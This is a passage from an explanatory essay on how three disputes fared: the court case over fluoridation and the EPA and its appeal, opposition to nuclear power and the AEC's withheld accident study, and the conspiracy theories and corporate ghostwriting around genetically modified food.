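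Chen's simplest calculation started from a hazard level of 4 mg/L of fluoride in drinking water, at which the parties hardly disputed the association with lower IQ. Dividing by 10 gives a safe level of 0.4 mg/L. American tap water has nearly double that, at 0.7 mg/L. He thought dividing by 100 would be more appropriate, because 4 mg/L was a dose at which researchers had seen an effect rather than one with no observed effect. That would make the safe level 0.04 mg/L.

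He also made the comparison using fluoride in pregnant women's urine. His hazard level was 0.28 mg/L, which a pooled analysis of the cohorts associated with the loss of one IQ point. Pregnant women in fluoridated American communities had a median level of 0.8 mg/L, and the most exposed 5% had at least 1.89 mg/L. The EPA objected that urine reflects all sources of fluoride, so Chen repeated the comparison using only the half he attributed to tap water. He also considered higher hazard levels, up to 1.536 mg/L. The margins are as follows.

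| Hazard level | Exposure | Margin (10 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mg/L in water | 0.7 mg/L in water | 5.7 |
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L, all sources | 0.35 |
| 0.28 mg/L in urine | 0.4 mg/L, tap water only | 0.7 |
| 1.536 mg/L in urine | 0.8 mg/L, all sources | 1.9 |

The arithmetic is correct, and every version falls short of 10, but the inputs are open to question. In his summary, Chen describes a one-point drop as the expected effect of 0.28 mg/L, but later in the ruling he labels 0.28 mg/L a BMCL, the lower confidence limit on the dose that produces the drop. The best estimate of that dose is therefore higher. At the *JAMA Pediatrics* figure of 1.63 points per mg/L, a one-point drop takes about 0.6 mg/L. At the same rate, the 0.4 mg/L that Chen attributed to tap water would lower a child's score by about two-thirds of a point, assuming that fluoride causes the drop and that the relationship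 is the same for pregnant women at low doses.

Another limit is that the Act required Chen to judge the risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", so he could not weigh healthier teeth against it. A tenfold margin makes sense for an industrial solvent, which has no benefit in drinking water, but it is a more awkward test for something people add on purpose, because a dose low enough to meet it may be too low to do any good.

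Chen wrote in the ruling that he had not established for certain that fluoridated water does any harm, only that the risk was too great for the EPA to ignore. He left the agency to choose a response, which could have been as mild as a warning label. The ADA (2025) and other organisations nevertheless urged the agency to appeal, calling the ruling a misunderstanding of the science. The Birch Society's magazine, The New American, welcomed the ruling. Its piece *Unreasonable Risk* accurately quoted Chen's figures on urine and tap water, so the society, which had helped to discredit the concern, could now cite a federal judge in support of it.

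### The appeal

The Biden administration appealed Chen's ruling, and the Trump administration continued the appeal even though its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had cited the ruling as one of his main reasons for opposing fluoridation (E&E News, *Trump admin fights historic fluoride ruling*, 2025). On 21 May 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set aside the ruling and sent the case back to Chen (*Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026).

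Their reasons were procedural. Chen first tried the case in June 2020, then paused it, partly to wait for the NTP's review. Both sides later asked him to decide on the evidence from that trial, but he refused and held a second in 2024. American courts expect the parties to choose the evidence, and the appeal judges held that he had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case". He must now rule using only the evidence from the first trial, without the NTP's final report or anything else from the second. He must also reconsider whether the plaintiffs are entitled to sue.

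The appeal judges did not discuss whether 0.7 mg/L is safe. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the decision important but narrow for that reason. Chen's finding no longer has legal force, but no higher court has rejected his reading of the science.

The plaintiffs then considered going to the Supreme Court. In their *Application for an Extension of Time to File a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Connett and Reeves, two of their lawyers, said they were still waiting for the Ninth Circuit to clarify what evidence Chen could consider about the plaintiffs' right to sue. Justice Elena Kagan gave them until 18 October to file, according to the Court's docket entry, *No. 26A179* (2026). Natural News, a partisan website, has since reported in *Appeals court reversal on fluoride ruling faces rehearing challenge*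 (2026) that the plaintiffs asked the Ninth Circuit on 12 November to reconsider. The usual deadline for such a request had passed in early July, so the report needs confirmation.

### Bans, and what it costs to stop

No federal law requires fluoridation, as the Network for Public Health Law's *Food and Water Watch, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* explains, and most communities that fluoridate have chosen to do so. Opponents therefore did not need to win in federal court. Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation in March 2025, and Florida followed in May. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said he had seen no dramatic difference between communities with and without fluoride, while Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called fluoridation "forced medication". DeSantis's objection is the one civil libertarians raised in the 1950s, and it does not depend on any study of IQ.

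Other states have held back. In Louisiana, for example, the Senate passed a ban in 2025 but a House committee rejected it. At the federal level, the EPA has begun its own review. The agency's announcement, carried by Water Online as *EPA Hits Key Milestone In Expedited Review Of Fluoride*, presents its protocol for assessing fluoride's toxicity as part of the administration's commitment to "Make America Healthy Again", Kennedy's slogan. Concerns about fluoride now have a powerful supporter in Kennedy, but he has also promoted false claims about vaccines, which gives scientists a new reason to distrust those concerns.

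Opposition to fluoridation is broader than it was in the Birch Society's day. *Victory! Court Requires EPA to Strengthen Regulations on Fluoride in Drinking Water* (2024), from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, makes the conventional argument that most of the benefit comes from fluoride applied directly to teeth, as in toothpaste, and that tooth decay has also declined in Western Europe, where 97% of people drink unfluoridated water. The comparison leaves out the fluoridated salt that some European countries use instead, but the point about toothpaste is a good one. A 2024 Cochrane review found that fluoridation had a much smaller effect in studies done after 1975, when fluoride toothpaste had become common. In those studies, it may have prevented decay in an average of about a quarter of a baby tooth per child.

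Small effects add up over a whole country. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Sung Eun Choi and Lisa Simon modelled what would happen if every American community stopped fluoridating its water. They estimated that children would have 25.4 million more decayed teeth over five years, at a cost of $9.8 billion. They assumed that fluoridation has no effect on IQ, so anyone who believes it does would have to weigh that effect against the added decay and expense.

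Calgary, in Canada, ended fluoridation in 2011, while Edmonton, in the same province, continued. Seven or eight years later, Lindsay McLaren and colleagues found decay in the baby teeth of about 65% of second-grade children in Calgary and 55% in Edmonton. The cities differ in other ways, but the gap had widened since Calgary stopped. Calgary's residents voted in 2021 to bring fluoride back, and the city resumed fluoridation in the summer of 2025, a few weeks after Utah's ban took effect.

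## Why did opposition to nuclear power keep its standing?

Opponents of nuclear power accused the American government of hiding deadly risks, much as opponents of fluoridation did. But few people came to regard the opponents of nuclear power as a conspiracy movement, partly because several of their accusations were true. Governors, senators and physicists took up their case, and national magazines reported it respectfully.

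Most of the accusations concerned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress had written this conflict of interest into law, so critics could explain why the agency might play down a hazard without supposing a secret plot.

### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published a report, WASH-740, estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. *Time* later judged that this scenario had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument. In 1964 the AEC asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory for an update, hoping for lower estimates. But reactors had grown larger, and the new estimates were higher, at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven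 Report (WASH-740)*.

Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes what happened next. Industry representatives saw the drafts and urged the AEC not to publish the results. In a two-page letter to Congress in June 1965, the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, gave no figures and said only that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate. When David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a reactor in California, asked for the study, an AEC commissioner replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Pesonen rightly accused the agency of suppressing the study. Twenty years later the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's licensing work in 1975, was still saying that the update "was never completed", though by then anyone could read seven binders of the working papers in its public document room.

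The scientists had assumed that every safety system failed, so the hidden figures did not show that such an accident was likely. From about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience, a consulting firm could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor per year. (Even if the chance were exactly one in 500, there would be about a 5% probability of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years.) The firm's experts guessed that the true figure might be as low as one in a billion. The AEC therefore had no good evidence that reactors were dangerous but could not show that they were safe enough, and it hid the extent of this uncertainty from the public.

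### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory the AEC funded. In 1969 they calculated that if every American received the permitted average dose of radiation, 0.17 rads a year, there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases a year. They asked for limits ten times stricter and said they still supported nuclear power.

AEC staff objected that the whole population could never receive a dose close to the limit, because the limit applied at the boundary of a plant. One commissioner estimated that all the plants then running, being built or planned would cause less than one extra case a year. Gofman and Tamplin had themselves said that actual exposures were far below 0.17 rads. Their estimate of the harm from that dose was high but not absurd. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the same dose would cause between 3,000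 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely 6,000.

The laboratory's managers made Tamplin revise a conference paper and later transferred 11 of his 12 staff. The AEC blamed budget cuts, but Walker concludes in his NRC history that the transfers were "retaliatory in intent and effect". Gofman and Tamplin were right that the agency had punished dissent. But Gofman also called one critic idiotic and said there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official. In March 1970 he wrongly predicted that the agency would soon relax its radiation standards, which its regulatory staff had been trying to tighten. In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design targets that would cut permitted exposure about a hundredfold, far more than Gofman and Tamplin had first requested.

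### Physicists, geologists and governors

Many early opponents fought a particular project for reasons that outsiders could check. At Bodega Head, north of San Francisco, Pesonen's allies included a landowner, Rose Gaffney, and their strongest argument was earthquake risk. The utility gave up the site in 1964. The Kansas state geologist challenged an AEC plan to bury radioactive waste in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons. The AEC had announced the plan without a thorough geological survey, and by 1972 the objections had proved well founded.

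The NRC's short history of nuclear regulation describes how a more technical dispute reached the public. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor depends on emergency water to stop its core from melting. In 1970 and 1971 engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, and about 90% of the water escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the test did not prove that a real reactor's emergency cooling would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet while it drafted new rules, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

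When the results came out, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), founded in 1969 by students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the rules as vague. The AEC opened hearings in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who both worked with the UCS, write that sixty citizens' groups joined forces for the hearings and relied on the UCS for technical expertise. So a group worried about its local plant had the help of Henry Kendall, a physicist who later won a Nobel prize. The hearings took 135 days and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the rules.

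The UCS continued its criticism, joining the Sierra Club in complaining that a new AEC study seriously underestimated the danger of accidents (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of that study's summary. Two months later about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted. The emergency cooling had started as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle because they misread what was happening. The accident supported the critics' general warning more than their specific doubts about the cooling system. Very little radioactivity escaped, and studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to it.

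After the accident, the NRC required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant, which gave state governments considerable power. Governor Mario Cuomo of New York said that nobody could evacuate Long Island and refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant. Its owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts tried the same tactic against the Seabrook plant, just across the border in New Hampshire, but it opened anyway.

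Supporters of nuclear power tried to portray the opposition as disreputable. Chet Holifield, a leading member of the congressional committee, complained of "kooks", and the AEC suspected that the coal lobby was paying the activists. The activists denied this. There was some basis for suspicion, since a group of supposed Long Island housewives at one protest against Shoreham included models hired by a public relations man. But the AEC itself had informally agreed with the coal lobby in 1965 that it would not criticise coal for air pollution and the lobby would not criticise reactors on safety.

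### What is known about Karen Silkwood

Karen Silkwood was a laboratory analyst and union activist at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. She died in a car crash on 13 November 1974, on her way to meet a union official and a *New York Times* reporter. Her union said she was carrying evidence of falsified records and that another vehicle had pushed her off the road. The American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *What Did She Know that Night?*, a broadcast about her death, added that she was about to expose black-market dealing in plutonium.

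In 1975 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the official investigations. Inspectors had found some substance in 20 of the union's 39 complaints about working conditions, and three of those 20 involved violations of the plant's licence. A quality-control analyst admitted retouching photographic negatives of welds with a felt-tip pen, though he said he was only covering flaws made in the darkroom. A federal task force concluded that the fuel rods met their requirements.

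In the week before Silkwood died, tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. The NRC concluded that it probably did not come from an accident at the plant, and that plutonium had entered two of her biological samples after she produced them. It found no evidence of how this happened. The highway patrol concluded that she had fallen asleep at the wheel, and the NRC had no authority to investigate her death. An NRC inspector saw papers in the car, and her boyfriend later received some about health and safety, but the union maintained that others had disappeared.

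The courts did not establish what caused Silkwood's fatal crash. A judge dismissed her estate's claim of a conspiracy to violate her civil rights, as the Environmental Law Reporter (1984) records, and only the contamination claim went to trial. The jury awarded $505,000 in damages and another $10 million to punish the company, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1979). The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984) calls the crash an "unrelated automobile accident", but the court did not have to decide that. The parties settled in 1986. An encyclopedia entry by Wilson and Davis (2023), *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, still describes her death as unexplained. Opponents of nuclear power could cite the jury's verdict without claiming that anyone had murdered her.

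### LaRouche's campaign for nuclear power

One of the best-known conspiracy movements of the period fervently supported nuclear power. Its leader, Lyndon LaRouche, ran repeatedly for president and accused the British queen of involvement in the drug trade. His followers sold the magazine *Fusion* at airports. Its publisher, the Fusion Energy Foundation, was LaRouche's project and perhaps the work he valued most, according to LaRouche PAC's *Eureka! Fusion Ignition! Now Let's Realize It in a Crash Program*. LaRouche PAC's *Pro-Nuclear CO2 Reduction is a Terrible Policy, With Deadly Results* treats opposition to nuclear power as central to a "zero-growth Malthusian movement", meaning one that seeks to limit population and industry.

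There is little sign that LaRouche damaged the nuclear industry's reputation. His movement promoted nuclear power, but most people already associated the technology with the government, their electricity company and manufacturers such as General Electric, so he never became its public face. This conclusion rests on a lack of evidence, however, since pollsters had little reason to ask about him.

Other supporters of nuclear power have conspiracy theories of their own. Devanney, in *The two lies that killed nuclear*, attributes the AEC's acceptance of a cautious model of radiation harm partly to a "carefully orchestrated Rockefeller campaign".

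### Did opponents exaggerate the risk?

Most scientists thought American nuclear plants were safe. Cohen and Lichter, in *Nuclear Power The Decision Makers Speak* (1983), surveyed 274 people with influence over American nuclear policy. Of the outside experts, 95% wanted nuclear power to expand, while all 12 leaders of activist groups wanted to halt its development and two-thirds of them also wanted to dismantle existing plants. The Christian Science Monitor's *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?* (1986) reports a poll of 1,000 scientists and engineers, who judged American plants safe by about six to one. But among the experts cited in television coverage from 1970 to 1983, critics outnumbered supporters by five to one.

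Rothman and Lichter (1987), in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy*, drew on this research to argue that fear of new technologies was partly a substitute for ideological criticism of American society. They also argued that journalists' politics had influenced their coverage and helped mislead the public about what scientists believed. The striking mismatch between scientists' views and television coverage does not establish the motive. Reporters who had caught the AEC misleading people also had a professional reason to seek out its critics. The outside experts in the 1983 survey included consultants to nuclear firms.

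Deaths per unit of electricity are stronger evidence of exaggeration. Our World in Data estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The toll from Chernobyl is disputed. Lisbeth Gronlund of the UCS estimated that the accident would eventually cause about 27,000 cancer deaths, far more than Our World in Data counts. Her estimate would raise the nuclear figure to roughly 0.3, still about a ninth of the rate for gas.

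After Fukushima, people shared a map of the tsunami's height as if it showed radiation spreading across the Pacific. An article in the magazine *CounterPunch* claimed that infant deaths in north-western American cities had risen by 35% after the accident. Michael Moyer of *Scientific American* found that the authors had compared deaths after the accident with those in only the four weeks before it, and that the increase vanished when he included earlier weeks. The United Nations committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute to radiation. Japanese authorities do attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed, so fear of radiation can also be dangerous.

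Opponents reply that an average based on past accidents is a poor guide to the risk of a rare catastrophe. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, which 11 of the 12 activist leaders in the 1983 survey considered a very serious problem, and waste that will outlast any government. They can add that wind and solar power are about as safe as nuclear power, so coal is no longer the only comparison. Cohen and Lichter accepted that the activists were not necessarily irrational, since they put moral and social questions ahead of technical ones. Slovic's work on dread suggests that many other people also care about more than the expected number of deaths. These are reasonable grounds for opposing nuclear power, but they do not justify false claims about infant deaths.

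### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Orders for new American reactors collapsed before Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered 41 in 1973 and only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The public still supported building reactors when orders fell. According to the NRC's short history, a poll first found more Americans against new reactors than in favour only after the accident. This timing counts against Cohen and Lichter's view that there were no new orders after Three Mile Island mainly because activists, citizens and the media had taken control of decisions from the experts.

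Demand for electricity had been doubling every ten years, but it grew much more slowly after the oil embargo of 1973. Reactors also proved far more expensive than they had first seemed. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse had sold complete plants at fixed prices to create a market, and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities then ordered reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had experience running one much larger than 200. The federal Energy Information Administration later found that reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times the original estimate.

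Protest accounts for some of that cost. In 1971 environmentalists won a court case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and the ruling forced the AEC to review environmental effects more thoroughly before granting licences. Safety rules also changed while plants were under construction. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that 72% of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Regulation and poor management each explain part of this, but nobody has worked out how much of the regulation was due to protest. Most of the fall in orders would probably have happened without protest, but opponents stopped particular plants, such as Shoreham, and made a recovery less likely.

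### Germany's exit and the return of support

Protest had more influence in Germany. In 1975 farmers and winegrowers occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the movement that grew from such protests helped create the Green Party. In 2000 a government that included the Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010 but reversed that decision after Fukushima, and the last three reactors shut in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. The movement's good standing helped it win the phase-out, which on this estimate did more harm than keeping the reactors running would have done.

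In the United States, nuclear power has regained support. The share of Americans who call it a good way to generate electricity rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change*. Safety is still the main objection. When the Pew Research Center (2025) asked opponents of new plants for their main reason, 44% mentioned safety. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 President Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. New York, where Cuomo had blocked Shoreham, now plans a new plant, according to Fortune's *Nuclear Power*.

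Under a federal programme, the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, will approve some reactor projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Trump Media to merge with fusion startup TAE Technologies in $6B deal*. The department also promotes nuclear power, so the arrangement partly recreates the conflict of interest that helped to discredit the AEC. This could revive the old suspicion of nuclear regulators.

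The merger in that headline gives opponents another argument. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Power Equals Trump Profits* (2026) calls nuclear power "inseparable from Donald Trump" and says that anyone who supports it is supporting his family's fortunes. Trump's financial interest is a fair reason to watch how his administration regulates reactors, but it has no bearing on how safe they are.

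## Did the conspiracy theories about genetically modified food help or hurt its critics?

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have added or altered in the laboratory, usually so that the plant can survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat it. American farmers adopted them quickly after 1996. By 2015, GM varieties covered 83% of the world's soybean land and 75% of its cotton land, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016).

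Critics of GM food, like critics of nuclear power, could show that the industry had misled people. But tests gave little support to the claim that worried the public most, that the food itself was harmful.

### Five objections and their evidence

Carolyn Lawrence-Dill, a plant scientist at Iowa State University, said in The Counter that people with very different objections end up in "one glob". At least five objections need separate answers.

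The weakest claim is that GM food is toxic. A National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops then on sale carried a different health risk from conventional ones, though it acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. The committee drew on about 900 studies, according to PBS's *GMO foods pose greater risk to agriculture than human health experts say*. It also compared disease in countries that ate a lot of GM food with disease in countries that ate little. One member, quoted in *Review of studies finds genetically engineered crops are safe* (2016), said they found no differences in specific health problems. These findings do not show that every possible GM crop would be safe.

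The objection about herbicides is much stronger. Edward Perry and colleagues reported in 2016 that American farmers who grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide than those who did not, although those who grew insect-resistant maize used about 11% less insecticide. Weeds have also evolved resistance to the herbicides, and the committee considered this a major agricultural problem.

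Genes and seeds from GM crops do spread where they aren't wanted. In 2000 StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. In 2006 an unapproved GM rice from Bayer got into the US harvest, and exporters lost sales. Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. Neither crop is known to have made anyone ill, but their companies could not keep them separate from other crops.

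Corporate control of seed is a real concern too. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a farmer could not replant patented soybeans without permission. The Department of Agriculture found that seed prices for crops that are now mostly GM rose 463% between 1990 and 2020, while the prices farmers got for their crops rose 56%. Farmers got better seed, so the increase in seed prices does not prove that companies were abusing their position. The committee wanted more research on whether concentration in the seed market was affecting prices, according to The Nature Institute's *GM Crop Yields*.

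The last objection is that people should be able to choose what they eat. As with the objection that people haven't consented to fluoridation, someone can hold this view without believing the food is dangerous.

### Pusztai's potatoes and Séralini's rats

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats had grown poorly and shown weakened immunity after eating potatoes with an added gene for a natural insecticide. He had not yet published the work. The institute suspended him within days and barred him from discussing it. The experiment had only six rats in each group, and reviewers for the Royal Society judged it flawed in design, execution and analysis. *The Lancet* still published part of it in 1999, alongside a critical commentary.

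Pusztai came to believe that the prime minister's office had phoned the institute about him. The institute denied it, and nobody has produced good evidence of the call. Whatever the reason, his treatment was harsh, and it gave campaigners the story of a silenced scientist, which was more memorable than the flaws in his data.

Gilles-Éric Séralini's 2012 study had a greater effect. He fed rats GM maize, the weedkiller Roundup or both for two years and published photographs of their large tumours. Journalists who wanted an early copy had to promise not to show it to other scientists, so the first reports contained no independent criticism. The rats belonged to a strain that often develops tumours in old age, and each group had only ten of each sex. Among the females, tumours appeared in 30% of the control group and in 50% to 80% of each treated group. A gap as large as the biggest of these,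 eight rats against three, would arise by chance about 7% of the time in a single comparison, and comparing nine treated groups with the controls made at least one such gap more likely.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but called the results inconclusive, which is an unusual reason for a retraction. Company documents later showed that the editor had made a consulting agreement with Monsanto, the maker of the maize and Roundup, shortly before the paper appeared. He said he was not under contract when he retracted it. Séralini republished the study elsewhere in 2014. A larger two-year experiment, which the European Union funded partly in response, found no harm from the same type of maize.

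By then Kenya had banned GM imports, citing Séralini. *The state of the 'GMO' debate* describes an analysis of newspapers from 2010 to 2014 that found his study significantly increased talk of risk in the Kenyan press. The ban lasted until 2022, nine years after the retraction.

### Depopulation, Zika and Russian state media

The more extravagant stories also borrowed from real events. In 1998 an American seed company and the Department of Agriculture patented a method of making crops produce sterile seed, which critics called Terminator. In 2001 a Californian company, Epicyte, announced that it had grown maize containing antibodies against sperm, for use as a contraceptive. Neither product reached the market. Conspiracy theorists nevertheless presented GM food as a secret programme to sterilise the poor. *Similar Attitudes, Different Strategies* found a Chinese version of the story on the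 website Zhihu, in which GM crops were an American weapon for destroying the Chinese people.

When the Zika virus spread through Brazil in 2015 and 2016, a rumour blamed GM mosquitoes that the British company Oxitec had released there to reduce mosquito numbers. Scientists had known of the virus since 1947, and Oxitec released mainly males, which do not bite. Another rumour blamed birth defects on a chemical that kills mosquito larvae, said to be made by Monsanto but actually made by a Japanese company, Sumitomo. The state of Rio Grande do Sul stopped putting the chemical in drinking water during the epidemic anyway, even though mosquitoes were spreading the virus.

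The Scientist reports that RT, a Russian state broadcaster, ran the headline "GMO mosquitoes could be cause of Zika outbreak, critics say". Lawrence-Dill and the sociologist Shawn Dorius compared articles mentioning GMOs (genetically modified organisms) on seven English-language news sites. RT published 34% of the articles, Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, 19%, Fox News 15%, and MSNBC less than 1%. Dorius argued that turning Americans against GM food would hurt an American industry and could benefit Russia.

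Gizmodo reported that the researchers had not contacted RT or Sputnik, and that an anti-GMO website had attacked them for working in a laboratory partly funded by maize growers. The funding is worth knowing about, but it does not change the counts. The Russian outlets' motive is harder to establish. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's GMO debate looks a lot like America's* points out that Russia has no large biotechnology companies and profits from selling its grain as "pure", so its media might have run such stories for domestic and commercial reasons too.

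Counting articles also can't show whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Russian coverage can't explain the original European opposition, because European governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998 and RT began broadcasting only in 2005. At most, Russian outlets amplified an established dispute, as they later did with 5G.

### Monsanto's ghostwriting

Monsanto's own conduct gave its critics a stronger argument than any of the conspiracy theories did. Many GM crops tolerate glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, so the company sold farmers both the seed and the weedkiller. In 2000 three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 a lawsuit revealed an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed another paper, which the company would write and outside scientists "would just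 edit & sign". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

The journal retracted the glyphosate review only in late 2025, after Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes asked it to, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The editor objected to the hidden authorship and to the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies. By then, other researchers had cited the review 614 times. Kaurov and Oreskes noted in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that it still supported a New Zealand public health guideline in 2024.

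Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the paper had acknowledged the company's scientists. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call on the journal to reverse its decision. They belong to a group of 66 researchers who argue that nobody has shown the paper to be scientifically weak, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Those credited with the two papers under investigation deny that Monsanto wrote them.

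A paper secretly written by a company can still reach correct conclusions. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", but it was judging whether the chemical can cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to at ordinary doses. The EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. A 2018 study of about 54,000 American pesticide users found no overall link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at issue in most of the lawsuits. A 2019 analysis focused on the most heavily exposed people estimated that their risk was 41% higher. About two Americans in a hundred develop this cancer, so even that estimate implies less than one extra case per hundred heavily exposed people. The EPA told The New Lede that its next assessment would not rely on the retracted paper.

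### What surveys show about opponents

In a survey of 1,001 American adults, people who believed conspiracy theories were only slightly more likely to reject GM food, which suggests that such beliefs were not the main reason for opposing it. The survey, reported by Lewandowsky, Gignac and Oberauer (2013) in *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science*, asked respondents to rate six conspiracy theories, none of them about food, and five statements about GM technology. Conspiracy belief had a correlation of −0.13 with acceptance of GM food, compared with −0.52 for vaccines. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two attitudes have in common, under 2% for GM food and 27% for vaccines.

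The link between conspiracy belief and doubts about GM food was real but tiny. Such doubts were far too common for conspiracy believers to account for them. Only 20% of respondents agreed that the technology was safe and reliable, and 38% disagreed, while 8% agreed that the moon landings were fake. Conservatism made no difference to views on GM food. China may be different, since *How does Information Exposure Affect Public Attitudes Toward GMO in China?* describes conspiracy theories about GM food as very popular there.

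For *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, then gave them 15 true-or-false questions on general science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Stronger opponents tended to know less science but rate their understanding of GM food more highly. Each extra point of opposition, on a seven-point scale, went with a test score 1.35 points lower, on a scale from −45 to 45, and a self-rating about a quarter of a point higher. In France and Germany, strong opponents also rated their own knowledge more highly, but the difference in their test scores was not statistically significant.

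The researchers anticipated that opponents might say people can object to seed patents without knowing about electrons. In a further study, 73% of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason for concern, and scientific knowledge is relevant to those concerns. But the test did not cover herbicides or farm economics, and someone who scores poorly on it can still be right about either.

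Neither survey can show what caused what. Belief in conspiracy theories may lead people to reject GM food, people who worry about GM food may find conspiracy theories more attractive, or distrust of large companies may produce both. The surveys also can't show whether activists resembled the public, or whether anyone rejected a sound objection because a conspiracy theorist had made it.

### Lost scientists, favourable laws

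Most scientists rejected the critics' claim that GM food is toxic. In a Pew survey, 88% of scientists thought it safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public, and in 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to end its opposition. Feeding studies had repeatedly failed to find the alleged harm, which is enough to explain the scientists' position without the conspiracy theories. The theories also didn't stop scientists from considering the critics' other objections. The National Academies committee examined resistant weeds and the cost of seed in the same review in which it rejected the claims about toxicity.

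Critics did much better with governments. *The evolution of media reportage on GMOs in Ghana* cites a count of 26 countries with full or partial bans on GMOs, 19 of them in the European Union, and names public fear for health as one of the main reasons. So false claims about toxicity probably helped the campaign, but it is much less clear that stories of depopulation did. European shoppers had a more immediate reason for distrust. In 1996 the British government, after years of insisting that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably died from eating infected beef. Since 2015 European law has also let each country ban GMO cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without showing any danger to health.

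Vermont began requiring labels on GM food in July 2016. That same month, the US Congress replaced Vermont's law with a weaker national one, which took full effect in 2022. Companies must disclose "bioengineered" ingredients but may do so with a code that shoppers scan. The Department of Agriculture also exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, if tests could no longer detect modified genes. A federal appeals court ruled against this exemption in October 2025. Polls had found that around nine in ten Americans wanted labels, so the demand extended well beyond people who believed the conspiracy theories.

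Europe has begun to relax its position on gene editing. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if ordinary breeding could have produced similar changes. This moved toward the scientists' position on safety. The agreement also partly met critics' concerns about herbicides, since plants edited to tolerate them would stay under the stricter rules. It did little to resolve the dispute over patents, because seed companies could still patent their plants.

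### Food aid and Golden Rice

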